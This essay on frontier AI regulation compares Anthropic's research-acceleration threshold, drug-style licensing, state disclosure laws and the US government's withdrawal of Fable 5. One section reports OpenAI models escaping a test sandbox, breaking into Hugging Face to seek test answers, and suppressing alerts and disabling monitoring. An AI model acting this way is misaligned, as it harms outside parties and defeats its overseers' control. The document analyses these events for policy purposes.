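On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. A company can meet this kind of threshold without any single model reaching a set level of capability, because Anthropic's definition can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

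Anthropic took the second route, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording changed within a week. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about one model.

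Counting expectations makes sense because a developer that waits for proof of faster progress may act too late. Faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterwards.

Outsiders, however, cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains little of the key evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it.

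The trigger is also vague, and no disclosure would fix that. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July 2026, and noted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. With a ninefold baseline, that means 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that nobody can measure reliably. In such a close case, whether the duty applies depends on who makes the estimate.

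It is less clear what the crossing obliged Anthropic to do. The company's plans at this level include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed a goal for such attempts against its biological and chemical weapons filters on 6 October, before it announced the crossing.

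Stricter promises, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply only once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models will qualify, the company can have met the threshold before some of the attached duties begin.

Anthropic slowed down on 30 November, putting off a release and limiting its employees' use of a new model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive proposed that legislation include speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it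 for research on more capable ones. The wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Still, a fixed wait is much easier to check than a "strong argument", at least for an evaluator inside the company.

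Anthropic's policy did not specifically require either the delay or the wait at this threshold. The episode suggests that a company judging itself will sometimes announce a crossing early, even when it could have argued the other way. But this crossing required little of the company. A company that had to stop work at the threshold would have a strong reason to put its estimate just below it, at 1.97, so having an outsider decide matters more when the duty is heavier.

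### The invented model at the threshold

The hypothetical model exceeds the American computing threshold and is 40 times over the EU's, so its developer must assess its risks under either system. The duty its hacking skill triggers depends on whose framework the developer has adopted.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, automating the discovery and exploitation of practically useful flaws counts as High, so the developer would need sufficient safeguards before release. Under Google's framework, the developer would first have to judge whether the model had reached the cyber threshold and, if it had, write a safety case. Anthropic's four levels do not include cyberattacks, although the company gave hacking as one reason for its delay in November. A developer that copied Anthropic's list would have to go beyond it to reach the same result.

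Suppose the developer accepts that the model has crossed the threshold. A margin no longer helps with this model, but the developer should test the next one sooner. The developer decides to offer the current model's full hacking ability only to security firms it has identified and to filter everyone else's requests. It must then argue that the filters will withstand attempts to get around them.

The developer could have prepared for this by writing down a stopping rule before it saw any results. For example, it could have promised to withhold the model if a hired team got working attack code past the filters within 200 hours. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, since a patient attacker might succeed after 300. But anyone with the team's report could tell whether the developer had kept its promise, which would be impossible if it had promised only "adequate" safeguards.

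## Licensing and government approval before release

Licensing takes the decision to release a model away from the company, which must wait for permission from a public authority. If the authority is unsure or slow, the model stays off the market. By contrast, when Anthropic concluded in November that it had met its own research threshold, nobody else had to agree.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what it calls approval regulation, which is much more demanding than a routine licence such as a street trader's permit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it for new medicines. A regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may do some or all of what it plans next. The two powers reinforce each other. The required tests give the regulator evidence it would otherwise mostly lack. The veto makes the scheme more than disclosure,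 and a firm that needs permission will test in the way the regulator wants.

### From application to withdrawal

A drug company registers its molecule with the FDA before it tests the drug on people. It first tests for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, then for safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then submits its trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label, and the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug.

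Approval can come with conditions, such as further trials. The regulator also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision. Companies run more experiments than they otherwise would because the regulator sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. A company with new drugs in development also wants to keep a good relationship with the regulator. That incentive should be strong in frontier AI, where a developer may need several approvals a year.

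The conditions attached to approval are the weak point. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI developer could replace its model several times in that period.

### What a licence could cover

Licensing frontier AI gained support in 2023. The psychologist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that AI needed something like the FDA, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their proposed framework for AI legislation. That July, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them employees of leading developers, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, and that abilities spread quickly from one developer to others.

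Anderljung and his co-authors wanted safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and a way to make companies comply. Licensing was one option for securing compliance, and another was to give a supervisor the power to enforce the standards. Their paper is best read as an early case for letting a government refuse approval. It came out before most companies had published a frontier AI framework, and it left open how a regulator would judge an application.

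Proposals also differ in what needs the licence:

| Licence for | What the applicant shows | Main weakness | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Competent staff, secure computers, sound procedures | A well-run company can still build a dangerous model | Stops all its frontier work |
| A training run | Planned size, security, expected abilities, stopping points | There is no finished model to test | Halts training, perhaps before the danger exists |
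| A release | Test results and safeguards for one model | Theft or internal use can do harm before anyone applies | Takes the model offline, unless others hold the weights |

A release licence most closely resembles drug approval, but Carpenter and Ezell explain that it may come too late. Someone could steal and run a model before its release, whereas a drug that fails its trials threatens few people. A training licence addresses this problem but relies on forecasts. The hypothetical developer could have accurately described its plan for 4×10^26 operations without knowing that the model would learn to hack at expert level.

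### A safety case as the application file

In a drug application the regulator's staff have to work out what the data show. A safety case would put the applicant's own reasoning in the file, so that reviewers could attack it step by step. For the invented model, the process might go like this:

1. The developer applies to offer the model through its own interface, with the full hacking ability reserved for security firms it has identified and filters for everyone else. It claims that this does not raise the risk of cyberattack to an unacceptable level.
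2. As evidence, it submits the capability tests, the report of the team it hired to break the filters, an inspection of its weight security and the timing of a shutdown drill.
3. The authority's reviewers look for defeaters and repeat the most important tests themselves.
4. The authority approves the release, refuses it, or allows a narrower one, perhaps to the security firms alone.
5. Each condition protects a premise of the argument. The developer must keep the weights private, report any serious way around the filters within 72 hours, and apply again before it adds training that could strengthen the model's hacking.
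6. If a premise fails, the authority suspends whatever depended on it. Broken filters would end public access but leave the security firms with theirs.

When licence conditions are tied to premises, the developer and the government both know in advance what would make the developer lose its licence. This approach also takes skilled labour. If each kind of risk took four person-months to review, as in the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, twenty frontier models a year with four risks each would need 320 person-months, or about 27 full-time reviewers, not counting the time to repeat any tests. A government could afford that many people, but it might struggle to hire them away from the companies.

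### Why the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell compare frontier AI with the conditions that make drug approval work, starting with a clearly defined product. Unlike a molecule, a model changes after approval, so a regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. Evidence is also harder to pool, because reports about a model may describe many different versions of it, while thousands of patients take the same pill.

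Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and researchers can estimate its probability from large trials. AI regulators have nothing comparable. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that supervisors run on financial institutions. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis underestimated the effect of falling house prices.

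A good test helps only if someone runs it honestly, and no one watches AI developers as closely as regulators watch banks. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and banks report hundreds of indicators to them every quarter. An AI developer could conceal a model or train it in a country with weaker rules, and companies that build products on a model may lack the information to test it properly.

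Some of these conditions hold for now. Few companies can pay for frontier training, and the data centres are large enough for their operators to notice a big training run. Both conditions would weaken if better algorithms let smaller groups build equally capable models.

Carpenter and Ezell see preapproval as a possible later stage of regulation. They consider enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles, and they would use registration, reporting and incident data to learn how to overcome them. They would keep the FDA's practice of revising its tests as science improves, and its attention to products already on sale. They also admit that waiting is dangerous because the worst harms could arrive first and be hard to recover from.

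### What the quality of the tests implies

A review that relies on poor tests can miss dangerous models and flag mostly safe ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted models are dangerous, and a review catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. The review would miss 4 dangerous models, and 98 of the 114 models it flagged would be safe.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
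|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Stopped or delayed | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Released | 4 | 882 | 886 |

The review cuts the share of released models that are dangerous from 2 percent to about 0.45 percent. But 86 percent of the models it holds back are safe, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1 and even a modest false alarm rate catches many of them. For half of the held models to be dangerous, the reviewers would have to flag only about 1.6 percent of the safe ones while still catching 16 of the 20 dangerous ones.

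At a 95 percent catch rate, one dangerous model would get through instead of four, but there would still be 98 false alarms. A more suspicious regulator would catch more dangerous models but also delay more safe ones, so reducing both kinds of error requires better tests.

Whether 98 delays are too many depends on the harm avoided. If each delay costs $50 million, together they cost $4.9 billion, or about $306 million for each dangerous model stopped. That is worth paying if every such model would otherwise cause a billion-dollar disaster, but not if only a tenth of them would, since the expected loss per model is then $100 million. This calculation leaves out the dangerous models that companies fix or never submit because they expect a review.

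In practice, the regulator would not know these rates. With 20 submissions a year, it would need 50 years to see 1,000, and on average only one dangerous model would arrive every two and a half years. Drug regulators can learn from large trials, but an AI regulator would have to test its own reviewers, for instance with models deliberately trained to hide a dangerous skill. If the reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted models, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent. They would catch a smaller share of models that hide their abilities in ways the test did not anticipate.

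### An order that disclaimed licensing

The United States moved towards government approval in 2026 without passing a licensing law. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

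Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded to fears of an "FDA for AI" the same day by saying that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from the conservative media site NewsBusters. The text is narrower than Sacks's description, because it only keeps officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence, and section 5 leaves intact the powers that agencies hold under other laws.

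The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a company could decline to take part and that the 30 days might be too short to find the problems. The threshold covered only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it. Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that the order directed agencies to build the kind of government benchmark that a compulsory system would need.

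### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Three days later, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign person without a licence. It did so using export controls, which are rules on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

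Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters. The company argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

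*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detail. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order was a false alarm of the kind in the screening example, at least for this technique. Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, but the government has not publicly made a technical case against it.

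On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

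Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). His wording resembles a licensing authority's, but nobody had published a standard that the model first failed and then met. Anthropic complained that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of such bypasses. It proposed scoring them by how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to discover.

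Under a licence built on a safety case, the government could have limited public access to Fable 5 while letting vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5. The reported bypass undermined the safety argument for Fable 5, which relied on filters, but had little bearing on the argument for Mythos 5, which relied mainly on restricting who could use it. The government instead used a tool designed to control who receives a technology, although it was apparently worried about what the technology could do.

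### The unpublished framework

OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Stratfor, a political risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch in early July.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 3 August and presented it to selected companies the next day. According to the news site Semafor, it told them that it would not publish the document. Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meeting. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that by their account the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts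 models whose American developers publish the weights.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so review before release matters most for open-weight models, which the framework exempts. The administration may have had other aims, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones, which a voluntary American framework could hardly cover.

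The framework's secrecy also prevents companies that have not seen it from preparing for it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that this benefits the large firms that have seen it. Some secrecy about the test questions makes sense, but that is not a reason for the administration to withhold the scope of the review, the deadlines or the way to challenge a decision.

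The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October. Open questions at that point included which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The White House had also reportedly been considering a different arrangement, with a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Lawfare Daily*).

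### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The government decides which models need review, who may have them early and when the public may use them. A company that has watched a competitor lose its newest product for 18 days will treat a government request as an order.

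People who usually disagree with Conner about regulation have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Industry executives also told the Wall Street Journal's Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

Sacks's denial doesn't rebut this argument, because it came ten days before the Fable 5 order and concerned only the executive order. The White House's position still has some support, since OpenAI agreed to a request that no licensing statute required it to accept, and the administration has used export controls against only one developer's models. If a developer with a covered model skipped the review and faced no consequences, the framework would look voluntary.

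The evidence so far supports Conner's view of the effect on the largest developers. The June order required a licence for foreign users, and OpenAI waited for clearance before its broad launch. But this falls short of approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because no law requires particular tests and no public rule links test results to permission. The country therefore has many of the drawbacks of a veto without the main benefit of approval regulation, which is that companies know what evidence they must produce and have a reason to produce it.

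It also lacks safeguards against misuse of the veto. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk", and outsiders cannot tell whether that dispute influenced the order. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process.

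The invented model is closed and hacks at expert level, so it probably falls within the framework. But its developer, with $2 billion in yearly revenue, may be too small to have received a briefing, and it cannot run the classified benchmark itself. The developer could ask the government whether the model is covered, hand the model over for 30 days and offer its safety case, but it would not know whether anyone would read the case or what a refusal would mean. Under a statutory licence it might wait longer, but if it was refused, it would know which claim the authority had rejected and could fix the filters, narrow the release or appeal.

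## Mandatory disclosure compared with safety cases a regulator must approve

Three American states have passed laws that require a developer to publish some documents and file others with a state office. The developer can release its model without anyone's permission, whereas a developer that needs a licence must wait for a decision. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) was the first of these laws and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

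All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard", since companies offer their models in all three states.

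### What a developer must publish or file

The main document SB 53 requires is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish and follow. It must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and the reasons for the change.

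Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day the model is released. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role outsiders played, and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

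The public does not see the other two kinds of filing. Every three months, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
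- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) copy most of California's law, differing mainly in deadlines, penalties and a few phrases.

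| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Report for each model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
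| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Incident that threatens lives | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
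| First yearly state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of compliance.

The redaction rules are the same in all three states. Without needing an official's approval, a developer may remove whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

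Only the state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller companies must also report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. Even for large companies, the fines are low. The invented developer earns $2 billion a year, so the $1 million maximum equals about four and a half hours of revenue. A company that broke its framework to release a model a week early could easily gain more than $1 million. The total fine may depend heavily on how courts count violations, which the statutes do not explain.

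From January 2027, no large developer may build, release or run a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. This rule resembles licensing, but neither state's law lets officials refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

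### How publishing could make a model safer

Disclosure works partly by turning a company's own policy into a legal duty. The voluntary thresholds described earlier were not binding, but in California a large developer breaks the law if it promises to test for a danger and then skips the test. The state also bans it from making materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance, unless the statements are both made in good faith and reasonable.

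Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies. A bank choosing between two models might see that one developer paid a team to attack its filters for 200 hours, while the other wrote only that its safeguards were "robust". Researchers can check whether the tests support the conclusions, and employees can notice when the published account differs from what they see at work. California and Illinois protect risk staff who report violations to the attorney general, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such provision.

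Disclosure also gives lawmakers evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, and they leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a way to check it. California still has to settle questions such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

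### Reporting the risk without judging it

None of the three laws requires a developer to conclude that its model is safe enough. A company could publish test results showing serious danger and release the model the same day, as long as its framework did not forbid the release. The main purpose of a safety case that a regulator must approve is to argue that the model is safe enough.

| | Filed disclosure | Approved safety case |
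|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The state must prove a violation | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable |
| Standard | The law's list of contents, the developer's own framework, and honesty | An outcome set by law or by the regulator |
| Reviewer's power | Can seek a fine afterwards | Can refuse, narrow or withdraw permission |
| Timing | On or before release day, with no wait | Before release, after a review of uncertain length |
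| Public access | Framework and model reports, with redactions; incident and internal-use reports stay secret | Depends on the law; the regulator sees everything, the public perhaps a summary |
| Cost to the state | A small office, which developers fund in New York and Illinois | Skilled reviewers and the means to repeat tests |

Filing needs far fewer staff than the roughly 27 reviewers estimated for licensing, and it would delay none of the 98 safe models held up in the screening example. But it would stop a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework blocked it, or if publicity or the prospect of a fine changed the developer's mind.

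Mandatory disclosure is better for public access. A regulator could approve a safety case that nobody else reads, and any weak premise its staff missed would stay hidden. Anyone can criticise a published report, but only the parts the company left in, which can be very little, as in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

### The invented release under both systems

The hypothetical developer is "large" and its model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, so all three laws would eventually apply, but only California's would apply if it released the model this month. Suppose its published framework contains the stopping rule from the section on thresholds, under which it will withhold the model if a hired team gets working attack code past the filters within 200 hours.

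| Event | Filed disclosure | Approved safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show expert-level hacking | The company summarises the results in its report, if it assessed them as a catastrophic risk | The company must argue that filters and customer checks keep the risk acceptable |
| The hired team succeeds after 180 hours | Releasing the model would break the framework and risk a fine, but the company can rewrite the rule | The claim about the filters fails, and the authority refuses public access |
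| Release day | The company publishes its report and goes ahead | The company may serve only the security firms it has identified |
| Someone posts a way around the remaining safeguards | Probably no report due | Report within 72 hours, under the conditions of the licence |
| A criminal uses the model to do $300 million of damage | Probably no report due | The authority reopens the case |

The developer could lower its limit from 200 hours to 150, which would put the team's success outside it. SB 53 would require the developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. On one reading, it could adopt the weaker limit and release the model the next day, before publishing either. A court might instead hold that the published version binds the developer until it publishes a new one. A legislature could settle the question by requiring publication before a change takes effect.

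The definition of catastrophic risk also fits this model badly. Its cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The main worry here is a person who uses the model as a tool, and the clause does not cover attacks that person directs, however large the damage. The company could therefore leave the most likely route to harm out of its transparency report. Under a safety case, the authority could insist on a top-level claim that covered both autonomous and human-directed cyberattacks.

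### An attack outside the reporting duty

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was a hard test of these definitions. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

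KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-out, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or do catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test. The statute is somewhat broader. Its fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, does not require an injury. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke that deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. The attorney general could therefore argue that the break-out qualified, but he would have to show that exploiting a software flaw is a "deceptive technique" and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first decision about whether to report, and the wording is loose enough that it can reasonably decide it doesn't have to.

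OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway, but the state learned more by investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Department of Justice, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told investigators its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered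 changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone, 2026).

If the figures are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents, even though the company had been more open than many. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures by July, and that the other companies' silence does not show whether they had any. California requires companies to notify people of data breaches but has no similar rule for a model that escapes its test environment without hurting anyone. Such near misses are the most important evidence for a disclosure law to collect.

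The suit relies on older law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, which in California includes deceptive business practices, and creating a public nuisance. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), his office's announcement, says that the company knowingly built and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The unfair competition penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. The older law is probably attractive because it lets a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

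### What the filings contain

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and most evidence on the quality of filings comes from individual cases. Stelling and colleagues' scores date from 2025, before publication became compulsory, so a later study could use them as a baseline to test whether the law has improved anything. California's first yearly report on incidents, due from January, will contain only anonymised totals.

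xAI's framework is the weakest filing that critics have singled out. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it "barebones" and says it describes the company's precautions in cursory and general terms. He thinks it still complies with SB 53, because the law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no standard for how well it must cover them. California has no realistic way to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide. Bullock makes this complaint even though he generally approves of the law's light touch.

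The other case involves a more detailed framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

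OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public does not know whether any official has examined the claim.

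A framework does not bind a company tightly if the company can wait until the day it releases a model to say what the framework means. An enforceable promise has to be clear enough for a court to apply without asking the company what it meant.

### Empty documents or enforceable promises

These two cases support the main criticism of disclosure without a quality standard. OpenAI faced an allegation because its framework contained a specific commitment about High-risk models. A watchdog would find it much harder to allege a violation by a company whose framework is as general as xAI's. The law penalises companies for breaking promises but leaves them free to make few, which gives them a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 amounts to adopting a voluntary safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it.

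Defenders can answer that even a poor document is useful. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandated transparency as the right starting point and says it holds developers to their safety commitments. Once every large developer has to publish a framework, customers and legislators can notice when one is thin and ask why. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but accepts that there is more to do.

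The disclosure record has already proved useful as evidence. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A court can weigh that report whether or not the company's framework was any good. There is less support so far for the claim that disclosure makes companies' promises enforceable. The only public accusation that a company broke its framework depended on an ambiguity, and the state's main lawsuit relied on other grounds.

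New York may get further, because the RAISE Act requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. From January, the attorney general could argue that a cursory document breaks the law. The act also lets the new state office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including on what developers disclose after an incident. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can do this as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department. A draft bill in Congress would let the department set a "minimum quality" for frameworks.

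A state could also require the most useful part of a safety case without having to approve it. Each transparency report would have to state a conclusion about whether the model's risk is acceptable, the argument for that conclusion, and the assumptions that would defeat it if they were false. Nobody would have to sign off before release, and a company could still argue badly, but the ban on misleading statements would then cover the company's conclusion about risk, which is the claim that matters most. The invented developer would have to sign a statement that its filters are good enough, with the hired team's 180 hours included in the evidence.

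## What outside assessors check: management systems, compliance or the safety of the model

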